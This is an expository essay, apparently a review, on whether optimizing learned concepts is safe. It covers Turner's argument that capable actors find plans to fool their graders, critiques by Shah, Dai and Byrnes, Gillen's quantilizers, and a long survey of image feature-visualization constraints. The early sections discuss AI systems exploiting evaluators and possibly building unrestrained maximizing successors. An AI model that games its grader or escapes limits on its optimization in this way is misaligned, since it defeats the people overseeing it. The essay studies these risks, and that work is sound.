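Turner thinks simple goals are no safer than complex ones, because a strong enough search would also find ways to fool a judge of flower-planting or dog-petting. He concludes that the problem comes from designing an agent to maximize an evaluation, not from the complexity of human values. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". His personal estimate was about 95% that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor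 of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader were somewhat smarter. People often hope a grader can stay ahead because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner argues that the grader loses this advantage when the actor knows how it works and designs plans to exploit it.

He accepted one exception, a grader that gives a score of one to a single plan, such as sitting in a chair and chewing bubble gum in an exact way, and zero to everything else. Such a grader has no errors to exploit, but it is useless for finding a plan its designers couldn't have written down themselves.

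### Having fun and finding what seems fun

Turner doesn't object to evaluation itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a free day and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but his goal is to have fun. Someone else might want only to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. Suppose both are offered a plan that would trick them into expecting a wonderful day and then bore them. The first person has every reason to turn it down, but the second should be delighted with it because he would rate it so highly.

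If a machine isn't trying to activate a concept, it is harder to explain how the concept could guide its decisions. Turner answers that a value is a large collection of learned habits, each of which affects decisions in certain situations. A person who values candy notices it in a shop, plans to get some when hungry, and salivates at the word. The person would still value candy if one of these habits disappeared or took a different level of hunger to trigger. Turner doubts that any part of the brain computes a candy score that one could safely maximize. A search for the situation that makes the relevant neurons fire hardest would probably find something bizarre, even though the person's liking for candy is genuine. If Turner is right, a grotesque "most face-like" image is poor evidence about how well a concept of faces works in ordinary use.

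Turner also sketched a planner in code. It starts with an empty plan, and a learned model suggests five changes. The planner predicts the result of each, adopts one that increases the expected number of diamonds, and repeats until no suggestion helps. This is closer to activation maximization than his description of values implies, since it too climbs toward a higher score in small steps. But gradient ascent on pixels makes whatever change raises the score fastest, whereas this planner chooses among changes suggested by its learned model. Much of its safety therefore depends on that model. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, likewise argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something had to generate those plans.

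Turner's other safeguard is reflection. A planner can predict the effects of how it searches, not only the effects of each plan. An AI that wants diamonds can foresee that searching every possible plan would end with one that fools it and leaves it with few diamonds, so it has a reason not to search that way. An actor that wants only a high score does have a reason to run that search.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, was not convinced. He argued that people reflect on their own thinking and still argue themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a society would have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and might find dangerous ones just as often. Turner replied that in most such cases somebody else had optimized the ideas to win people over, but he conceded that Dai's examples made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he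 had assumed. Dai also feared that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose out to one that does. Turner thought the maximizer would lose out, because it has to spend effort protecting its judgement from the plans its own search finds.

### Whether instilled values escape the problem

Shah's main objection is that Turner compared a flawed grader with values that someone had instilled successfully. The mother could also instill the wrong values. Her son might come to value difficult work for its own sake, and take harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds will reward an AI for making pictures. A trainer who rewards an AI for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks may get an AI that fills the universe with clear quartz.

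Turner answered that values can be imperfect without being disastrous. Two people obsessed with diamonds may prefer different colors, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. Shah agreed that losing one habit out of thousands does little harm. He worried about an AI whose habits all point to the wrong thing, because it would pursue that thing with all its ability.

A defender of Turner's position then argued that using a grader adds a requirement. To instil a value, a designer has to get the AI to care about the right thing, whereas a designer who uses a grader has to get the AI to care about the grader's score and also find a grader that it can't exploit. Shah replied that instilling the right value may already require a good grader, because trainers who can't judge the AI's plans accurately will reward the wrong ones. He admitted that this argument was loose, since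 judgement that is good enough for training might not be good enough for a grader that the AI is trying to exploit.

During training, people only need to judge the situations that come up, whereas a grader has to be right about every plan the actor might think of, including plans that nobody will ever carry out. Turner's argument depends on this difference, which is real but shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that acts in the world for years will meet situations unlike any in its training, and its instilled values have to work there too.

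Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built like a brain might behave, objected that the agent itself decides which plans count as deceptive. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the AI ends up with a slightly different idea of a diamond. Some plans that the programmer sees as exploiting an error will seem to the AI like clever new ways of making diamonds, so it has no reason to avoid them. In Byrnes's view, Turner has hidden the conflict between the search and the programmer's intention without removing it.

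After they talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added a note that his criticism applies when an AI mainly or only optimizes the grader's score, not to every system that contains a grader. He told a critic with a similar objection that a child who prefers mocha to his father's latte isn't searching for ways to exploit the difference. That is true, but the child's plans may still suit the father badly.

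Reflection helps against prediction errors. If an AI expects that a plan will only make it believe it has diamonds, it can reject the plan because it wants the diamonds themselves. Reflection helps much less when the AI predicts the result correctly but its concept of a diamond is wrong. An AI whose concept includes clear quartz can foresee every detail of a quartz-filled universe and still approve of it. The fooling images are failures of the second kind, because the classifier received each whole image and still misclassified it.

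### Soft optimization

Some researchers would keep the score and limit how hard the system optimizes it. The reference page *Mild optimization* (2025) describes a system asked to paint one car pink. It paints the car and stops, although more work could have raised its score by a tiny fraction.

Jeremy Gillen developed a version of this idea in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). It builds on the *quantilizer*, an earlier proposal that Jessica Taylor analysed. A quantilizer takes a supply of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original supply. If $q = 0.01$, a disastrous plan that turns up once in a million ordinary plans has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being picked, even if the judge scores it highest.

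The same reasoning limits the harm from errors in a learned value. As before, let $U$ be the true value of a plan and $U'$ the learned one, but now let $\epsilon$ be the *average* size of the error over ordinary plans. Picking from the top fraction can multiply that average by at most $1/q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q[U'] - \frac{\epsilon}{q},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over the plans that the quantilizer might pick. A full maximizer is safe if the error is small for every possible outcome. A quantilizer can tolerate enormous errors on strange plans, provided they are rare among ordinary ones. Many more learned values meet this weaker condition, and in that sense the target is bigger.

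Suppose the learned scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the average error is one point. Picking at random from the top 14% guarantees an average true value of about 86. Picking from the top 1% raises the average score to 99.5, but the average error among those plans could be as high as 100, so the guarantee is worthless. The machine can safely optimize harder if the learned scores are more accurate. With an average error of 0.01 points, the best choice would be the top 1.4%, which guarantees an average true value of about 98.6.

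Turner and Baker had asked where a quantilizer's plans would come from and who would set its cutoff. Gillen answered that the plans should come from a model that imitates people, or from another source whose results people can evaluate, and that the cutoff should follow from how reliable the learned value is. Engineers can estimate that reliability by testing the value on examples they kept out of training. His method takes all the value functions consistent with such a test and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result across them. This often gives an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain.

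Quantilizers are less capable as a result. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would do the job, a quantilizer can find it reliably only by multiplying the possible error by a billion. Safety margins make this worse. Gillen cites a theoretical guarantee that a digit classifier errs at most about 16% of the time, when the estimated true rate was 1.8%. The test also gives no information about situations that never occur among ordinary plans. Gillen conceded that owners would be tempted to loosen the limit, and that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes. One reader noted that other restraints also come with guarantees, including a penalty based on how far the probability distribution of the AI's behaviour departs from that of ordinary behaviour, as measured by *KL divergence*. The choice among these restraints depends on which errors people expect.

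Gillen has since written that most of his work from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), he compares the extreme solutions that optimizers find to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in a strange way that fails on new data. He suggests that the methods engineers use against overfitting could also help with extreme solutions.

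### Editing a concept into the goal

These arguments bear directly on proposals to find a concept inside an AI and make it the AI's goal, such as the one in Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He assumes an AI in which one part produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a value, much as he believes the brain does. If somebody you idolize tells you that the moon is wonderful, you may come to like everything connected with it, and perhaps volunteer to go there. Engineers would deliberately cause a similar change in the AI by finding the activations that correspond to "human flourishing", giving them a very high value, and perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. The AI would then judge plans by how well they activate that concept. Byrnes doesn't know whether the result would be good, but he knows of no strong reason why it couldn't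 be.

The edited AI would not necessarily be the kind of actor Turner warns about. It would judge a plan to make itself falsely believe that people were flourishing by its current values, and reject it. But it would still rank its plans by the activation of a concept, as in Turner and Baker's diamond case. The edit might work roughly as Byrnes hopes if the AI considered only a few sensible plans, but a wide search for the plan with the highest activation would select for errors in the concept, and the edit doesn't determine which kind of search the AI does.

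Setting the value of everything else to zero makes such errors more dangerous. In Byrnes's simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. A bizarre plan that strongly activates "human flourishing" might also involve cruelty or deceit, and an AI that still disliked those things would value the plan less. Byrnes suggests setting the other values to zero "just to be safe", but doing so removes this check. He expects that the AI would need to regain some other values, at least so that it remembers to charge its batteries.

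Engineers might also pick the wrong concept. If they look for activations that occur when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the AI's concept of a person saying those words. Byrnes would study when the activations occur and what they connect to before making the edit. Even the right concept might split into several as the AI learns more or considers unfamiliar plans, and he has no way to control what the AI would then decide to value.

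Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to build a planner that only tries to activate the concept as strongly as possible, but it doesn't show that the concept is accurate enough for a gentler planner to use. With soft optimization, engineers could measure the concept's accuracy on ordinary plans and limit the search accordingly. That could work for the kinds of task Gillen had in mind, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematics problem. But Byrnes wants the edited AI to bring about a much better future than the present, and nobody has ordinary plans for that to test the concept on.

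## Hand-made constraints that made the images recognizable

Researchers who wanted recognizable pictures mostly added constraints to the search instead of softening it. Their results bear on whether a natural-looking image gets its look from the learned concept or from the prior, a question that Grace's portraits left open. Simple constraints are the most informative because they add so little information of their own. A rule that neighbouring pixels should have similar values contains no information about bell peppers, so if a search under that rule produces a bell pepper, the pepper came from the classifier.

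Most of these methods replace the activation $a(x)$ with a penalized objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \;\bigl[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr].$$

The *regularizer* $R(x)$ is small for images that share some property of ordinary photographs, such as smoothness, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. When $\lambda$ is zero the search is unconstrained. When $\lambda$ is huge the activation hardly matters, and a smoothness penalty would give a picture of one uniform colour. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version without an explicit penalty, which alters the image directly at every step:

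$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t}.$$

Here $r$ might blur the image slightly. This version is more flexible because $r$ need not have a gradient.

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strongly they constrain the search, from an unconstrained search, which produces adversarial examples, to a search through existing photographs. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but show less directly what the network responds to, because the pictures may also contain things that merely tend to appear alongside it.

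### Why limiting the size of the pixels is not enough

The oldest penalty, used by Simonyan's group, is the sum of the squared pixel values. It discourages glaring colours but does little to reduce static, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a unit takes two numbers as input and computes the score $w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (1, 3)$. Across ordinary inputs, both numbers average zero, but the first has a variance of 100 (standard deviation 10) and the second a variance of 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1). The first number therefore accounts for nearly all the variation in the unit's score on these inputs, even though the second has the larger weight.

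If the only rule is that the input must have length 10, the best input is $(3.16, 9.49)$, which points in the direction of the weights and scores 31.6. Its second number is about 95 standard deviations from the average, so no ordinary input would resemble it. A size penalty doesn't fix this, because maximizing $w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|x\|^2$ gives $x = w/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ shrinks the input without changing its direction. Even at length 1, the second number would be more than nine standard deviations from the average.

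A better penalty makes movement expensive in the directions in which ordinary inputs vary little:

$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x, \qquad x^* = \frac{\Sigma w}{\lambda} \;\propto\; (100,\; 0.03).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the two variances, and the penalty uses its inverse. When $\lambda$ is about 3.17, the best input is roughly $(31.6, 0.01)$. It also scores 31.6 but lies only about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, even though it is more than three times as long as the first input. Length was therefore the wrong thing to limit. The unit is the same in both cases, so all the improvement comes from knowing the two variances.

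The numbers in this example are realistic for images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and in photographs the power of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its frequency. A pattern that repeats 100 times across the picture so has about one ten-thousandth the variance of one that repeats once, the same ratio as 0.01 to 100. Training on photographs does little to constrain how a network responds to strong fine patterns, because the photographs contain none.

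### Smoothness and small movements

*Total variation* penalizes roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{\text{TV}}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Bigl(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\Bigr).$$

A row of 224 pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has 223 differences of 1, so its penalty is 223. A row that is black on the left and white on the right has a penalty of 1. The penalty is therefore large for static and small for a single outline, but it is also large for fur, feathers and stripes.

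Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Each blur weakens every wave pattern, the fine ones most, which Olah and colleagues point out in *Feature Visualization* is equivalent to a size penalty that grows with frequency. Blurring is a crude version of the inverse-covariance penalty. It requires no measurements, only the knowledge that fine patterns are weak in photographs. But it also removes real edges, so some researchers replaced it with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges.

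Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image by a small random amount, so the search in effect maximizes an average:

$$\arg\max_x \;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[a(\tau(x))\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. A checkerboard may excite a unit only when its squares line up exactly with the network's filters. A shift of one pixel swaps black and white, and much of the gain disappears from the average. An eye or a wheel still looks like one after the same shift. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, and at each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They found that even small transformations were very effective, especially in combination with a method that suppresses high frequencies.

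These constraints turned static into recognizable pictures, but mostly of parts of objects. A picture made for "bell pepper" might contain several scattered pieces of shiny green skin, and one made for "ostrich" several heads without bodies. The penalties only make small neighbourhoods of the image look right. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network had learned the whole pepper or only its telltale parts, and note that the search might be to blame. When a method changes pixels one by one, adding another patch of green skin is easier than arranging the existing patches into a pepper.

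An earlier experiment, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), supports the second explanation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suspected that different areas of the image were turning into different kinds of pepper, such as red and green. They sorted the training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged 15 photographs from the middle of each cluster, and began a separate search from each blurry average. They constrained the searches with total variation and random shifts, and the network was a close relative of AlexNet. The searches produced a single red pepper on a white background, green peppers on the plant, and several other coherent scenes. For "movie theater", they produced both the rows of seats inside and the front of the building at night.

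The team also tried to get a single object without using any photographs. They began with heavy smoothing, which tends to leave one blurry shape in the middle, and then refined the pixels near the centre more than those at the edge. The resulting images had far fewer duplicated parts, although the method doesn't guarantee a single object. The team concluded that classifiers store more about the overall appearance of things than they need to tell classes apart. The averaged photographs give the search some information about layout, so the method without them is better evidence for this conclusion.

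In one of their results, some of the images made to activate "grocery store" showed rows of produce, and the network gave higher scores to "custard apple" or "fig" than to "grocery store". An unconstrained search would easily have made "grocery store" the top answer. With the constraints and the new starting points, the search stopped at a picture that a person would find reasonable but that scored far below the maximum for "grocery store".

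### Changing the path of the search

Penalties and random transformations both change which image is best. Random transformations do this by replacing the activation with its average over the transformed images. Other methods, which engineers call *preconditioning*, keep the same best image and change only how the search moves.

*Feature Visualization* made one such method popular. The search adjusts the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image (its Fourier representation) rather than its pixels, with each frequency rescaled so that all have equal energy in typical images. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and searched over combinations of colours that vary independently. The pictures looked much better and formed faster, though the team cautioned that it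 is difficult to compare methods fairly because each has its own settings to tune.

In the two-number example, the equivalent is to write $x_1 = 10z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.1z_2$ and search over $z$. The score becomes $10z_1 + 0.3z_2$, so the steepest direction in $z$ is $(10, 0.3)$, which corresponds to $(100, 0.03)$ in the original numbers. The search therefore starts in the same direction that the inverse-covariance penalty gives. But if the length of $x$ is still limited to 10, the best input is still $(3.16, 9.49)$. The search first reaches the limit near $(10, 0.003)$, with a score of about 10, and can then improve only by moving slowly along the limit toward the strange input. The result is therefore sensible only if the search stops early enough.

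This example has one peak, but a real network has many. New coordinates can change which peak the search climbs, and the search might stay on a natural-looking one permanently. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their coordinates did this or only changed the search's speed. The slow progress of their longest searches suggests that the coordinates mainly change the speed, but they also seemed to reduce the static when the team switched off every other constraint. Blurring the gradient instead of the image raises the same doubt, since fine patterns can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing toward them.

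In any system that optimizes a learned concept, a penalty continues to apply however long the search runs. Good coordinates may help only if the search is short or gets stuck, so more computing power could make them ineffective.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

The Fourier method worked on the networks of 2017 but failed on deeper ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried it on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. On average, the images had far more energy in fine, high-frequency patterns than photographs do. The team had not seen this in older networks, and argued that in very deep ones these patterns eventually appear in the images no matter how many random transformations one adds.

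Their method, MACO, turns a preference for natural frequencies into a fixed rule. Every wave pattern has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their averages over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r\,e^{i\varphi}\bigr), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[a(\tau(x))\bigr].$$

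Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves back together. The search cannot build up strong static because the fine patterns never get stronger than they are in an average photograph. People recognize objects mainly by phase, which the search can still change. Natural magnitudes with random phases look like clouds, so if a shark appears, the arrangement of the waves came from the classifier.

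Fel and colleagues made 500 pictures for each of three modern networks and tested them on six other classifiers. For a deep convolutional network, the other classifiers assigned their pictures to the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for pictures made with the older Fourier method. For one of the transformers, the range was 48% to 84%, compared with 25% to 62% for the Fourier method. These scores are useful because a picture that depends on a quirk of one network should often fail on another, although networks trained on the same photographs may share some quirks.

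The team also tested 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to say which copy would activate an output unit more. Those who had first seen MACO's pictures for that unit did significantly better than those who had seen the older method's. The older pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

A further test measured how much the constraints lowered activation. On one transformer, the full version of MACO reached an average logit of about 5.1. Without its random crops and added noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class, from 572 to 707 on the team's distance measure. The older method showed the same pattern, with its logit rising from 3.2 to 12.4 when the team removed its transformations. Fel and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between the logit and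 the image's plausibility. The full version of MACO beat the full version of the older method on both measures, so the trade-off isn't strict. But the highest logits came with the least plausible images, and fixing the magnitudes alone did little to lower the logit.

This supports both sides of the dispute over faces. Grace's side can point out that the classifier supplied the shark, given only an average spectrum and some random cropping. But Soares asked for the highest-scoring image, and the recognizable images score less than half as high as the implausible ones.

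Fel and colleagues warn that constraining images to look realistic can hide a network's reliance on something that doesn't look natural. An accurate picture of what such a network responds to may have to look unnatural as well.

### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compares the generated image with real reference photographs inside the network instead of maximizing an activation. The references for a class are random photographs of it, and those for an inner unit are the patches that activate it most. The method works on each channel, which is a set of units that respond to the same feature at different positions. It sorts the channel's activations for the generated image and for the references, then changes the image until the two sorted lists match. An image crowded with dog faces produces many high values in a dog-face channel, while a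 real photograph produces only a few, so the method removes the extra faces.

An inner unit that detects ears may have reference patches full of grass, because dogs often stand on grass. For inner units, VITAL therefore also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit, which removes most of the grass. It keeps two of the old penalties, on total variation and the size of pixel values, to clear up small blemishes.

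The team compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that raises the class logit while also matching feature statistics. They used two models to classify each picture: the network that the picture came from, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images to match pictures with text. The table gives the share of pictures that each model classified correctly.

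| Network | Pictures | Same network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet50 | Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | Fourier | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
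| ViT-L-16 | Real photographs | – | 64.8% |

ResNet50 recognized all of DeepInversion's images, but CLIP recognized fewer than a third, which is a reason to avoid evaluating images with the network used to make them. MACO's low scores are harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues had found that other classifiers recognized most of its images, but they used a different version of ResNet and larger images. Such rankings evidently depend heavily on the details of the test.

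In a study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues found that participants gave high ratings for matching a given word far more often to VITAL's pictures than to pictures from the other methods. Participants' own descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the true class. The pictures are not photorealistic, and the team compares some of them to Édouard Manet's paintings. Like the other methods, VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, because its sorted list of activations doesn't record where in the image each one occurred.

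VITAL produces the clearest pictures of these methods, but it is the least informative about maximizing a concept. It optimizes an image so that its activations resemble those of real examples, which is closer to producing Grace's typical faces than Soares's most face-like face. It also needs suitable examples, and a designer who could supply enough good examples of the desired result would have less need for a search.

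### Searching many resolutions at once

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) went back to maximizing and used no reference images. They used CLIP, which turns a picture or a caption into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Training gave matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, but never required CLIP to produce an image. To draw "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", they searched for an image whose embedding points in the same direction as the caption's.

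The image is a sum of layers of different sizes, from a single pixel to the full 224 by 224:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Bigr).$$

$P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, and the tanh function keeps the final values between 0 and 1. The search stretches every layer to full size, adds the layers up and adjusts them all together. In their main experiments, Fort and Whitaker took 100 steps, shifted the image by up to 56 pixels, added random noise, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models, though one model is enough.

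The layers change the path of the search but rule out almost no images, because the largest layer could produce nearly any image on its own. If the gradient points toward brightening a whole region, the contributions from the region's pixels add up in the coarse layers as well as the fine ones, and the combined step is large. If it points toward a checkerboard, the contributions cancel in the coarse layers and only the finest layers change. Broad shapes therefore grow quickly and static grows slowly, much as in the rescaled version of the two-number example.

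The results look like pictures of volcanoes, winter streets and national flags, and their power falls with the square of frequency, as it does in photographs. Fort and Whitaker also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Optimizing the pixels directly gave the usual adversarial patterns. Adding random shifts, noise and the extra CLIP models gave some structure, but a coherent picture appeared only when the layers were added too. The layers also didn't work without the shifts and noise. This comparison rests on example images, and Fort and Whitaker had no full theory of why the layers work so well.

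In 2014 Nguyen's group attributed the fooling images to the difference between classifiers and generative models. A common version of this explanation is that a model trained only to tell things apart lacks the information needed to draw them. Direct Ascent Synthesis is strong evidence against this, at least for CLIP. The method's stack of layers and random shifts don't specify what a volcano looks like, or that snow settles on roofs, so that information must come from CLIP. The method could even recover a photograph's main objects, colours and layout from its embedding, which has about 300 times fewer numbers than the photograph.

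The original explanation still holds in a narrower form. CLIP contains enough information to draw a volcano, but its score doesn't distinguish the drawing from static, which can also match the caption almost perfectly. Models like CLIP don't estimate how probable an image is, and the layers, shifts and noise partly make up for this. The missing part is surprisingly small and general. This supports Grace's view of how much machines learn about a concept, but gives less support to the hope that a strong optimizer would find the volcano using the score alone.

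Fort and Whitaker describe their result as a fact about all discriminative models, meaning models that learn to tell inputs apart. That goes further than their evidence. CLIP learned from captions, which is a much richer task than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and some versions of CLIP made poor pictures for no obvious reason. The search also often wrote the name of the thing into the image. To discourage this, they made the search move away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" while it moved toward the caption.

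### Concept directions and latents in newer networks

Researchers now apply activation maximization to directions that represent whole concepts, and they still need the same constraints. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter", subtracted the average over 100 other words, and searched for an image that produced activations in the same direction. They expected an unconstrained search to find patterns that exploit quirks of the model, so they used Direct Ascent Synthesis and gave extra weight to the centre of the image.

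They tested more than 100 concepts by telling another model, GPT-5, the category and asking it to name what each picture showed. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons, but almost none of the famous people. Without the category, it reliably recognized only animals. Many pictures contained written words instead of the thing itself, and many that GPT-5 recognized would mean little to a person.

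In Gemma's middle layers, the method failed for nearly every concept. Wybitul and colleagues found a possible reason in a separate test that involved no search. In roughly those layers, the directions for "apple" and "orange" matched white noise better than they matched photographs of the fruit. A second model, InternVL 3, didn't have this problem. When white noise already scores higher than real photographs, a longer search for the highest score is unlikely to produce an image of the fruit.

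Other recent work relies on the older constraints. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for concepts such as "car" and "horse" in an image classifier. They note that maximizing the match with a concept's direction often produces high-frequency artifacts, so they used random rotation, scaling and cropping to avoid them. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, maximized sparse autoencoder latents, including one for golf balls, with penalties on the size of pixel values and on total variation, as well as random shifts, scaling and rotation. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) adds random noise that decreases to zero over 2,048 steps, so that large shapes, which are less affected by noise, form before details.

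*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder latents, each of which is supposed to respond to a single thing, need less help from constraints. It compared latents with raw units from the same layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and tuned the constraints on the first 30 of each. Latents gave much clearer pictures, including human figures, roses and waterfall foam, while raw units gave mixtures such as eyes, paws and fur. But both kinds collapsed into high-frequency noise in every case tested unless the search began from a picture that the generator had made with the target amplified. That starting picture comes from a learned model of images, so the hand-made constraints were only partly responsible for the results.

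Raw units and latents also needed different constraints. A mild total variation penalty and a smoothed gradient helped with raw units, but smoothing spoiled the pictures for latents. Latents did better with a penalty that kept the overall average and spread of the generator's compressed image code near their normal values. In one case, that penalty and stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into a clear picture of cables, like the real images that activated the latent.

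Even the successful pictures were extreme inputs. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a latent that responds to compositions running from the top left to the bottom right, and the search produced delicate coloured strokes in that direction. The strongest of these pictures activated the latent at 10.6, while the highest value they had observed in normal operation was between 3 and 4.

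## Learned models of natural images as the constraint, and what they cost

Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed an image generator to supply their starting pictures. Other researchers have used a learned model of photographs throughout the search, which produces the most realistic pictures. But unlike a smoothness rule, a model trained on a million photographs contains a good deal of information about what bell peppers look like, so a realistic pepper may come from that model rather than the classifier.

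### Searching the inputs of a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the search over pixels with a search over the inputs of a generator. Their main target was CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. One of CaffeNet's later layers summarizes an image as a code of 4,096 numbers, and the generator turns such a code back into an image. The generator was trained to produce images that resembled the originals, caused similar activations in CaffeNet, and could not be distinguished from real photographs by a discriminator.

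The search leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts only the code:

1. Start with a random code $h$.
2. Let the generator turn it into an image, $G(h)$.
3. Run the image through the target network and measure the activation $a(G(h))$.
4. Compute how the activation would change with each number in the code, by following the gradient back through the target network and then through the generator.
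5. Adjust the code to raise the activation, and repeat.

In symbols,

$$h^* = \arg\max_h\;\bigl[a(G(h)) - \lambda\|h\|\bigr].$$

The penalty on the size of the code was small. The team also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs usually produce, which improved the pictures substantially.

Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, roughly as they vary together in photographs, so the search rarely produces static. When the team used a generator for an earlier layer, where each number describes only a small patch, the pictures again filled with repeated fragments. Codes from the later layer, which describe the whole image, produced single, coherent objects such as a table lamp or a candle.

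The method's weakness was that it kept producing nearly the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it always made a close-up of a few flowers on a green background. The pictures resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most, and showed little of the whole class's variety.

### Adding a pull toward ordinary images

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted a varied sample of cardoons instead of a single maximum. They started from Bayes' rule, by which $p(x|y)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y|x)$, and used a sampling method that climbs toward probable images while adding noise. Each step changes the image by the sum of three parts:

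$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_3 z.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more ordinary, the $\epsilon_2$ term makes the classifier more confident of the chosen class, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds random noise $z$ for variety. Setting $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero gives the unconstrained search that produced the fooling images. The old penalty on large pixel values also fits the formula, because it amounts to assuming that images follow a bell curve centred on the average image.

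Nobody can calculate $p(x)$ for photographs, but the formula only needs its gradient, and a network that removes noise can supply an estimate. Suppose a network $R$ has learned to clean images after someone added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The change it makes to an image points toward more probable images:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

This worked poorly on pixels, so the team applied the same idea to the generator's codes. To clean a code, the generator turns it into an image and CaffeNet turns that image back into a code, which tends to be more realistic than the original. This produced realistic and varied pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but making $\epsilon_1$ large pulled them toward generic images that no longer belonged to the class.

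The formula describes a sampler, but the settings that gave the best pictures make it closer to a maximizer. The team set $\epsilon_2$ to 1, $\epsilon_1$ to 0.00001 and the noise to $10^{-17}$, whereas proper sampling would weight $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ equally and add far more noise. Much of the constraint must therefore have come from the generator, which can produce only a limited range of pictures. The slight pull toward ordinary codes still mattered, because without it the search moved between different pictures much more slowly.

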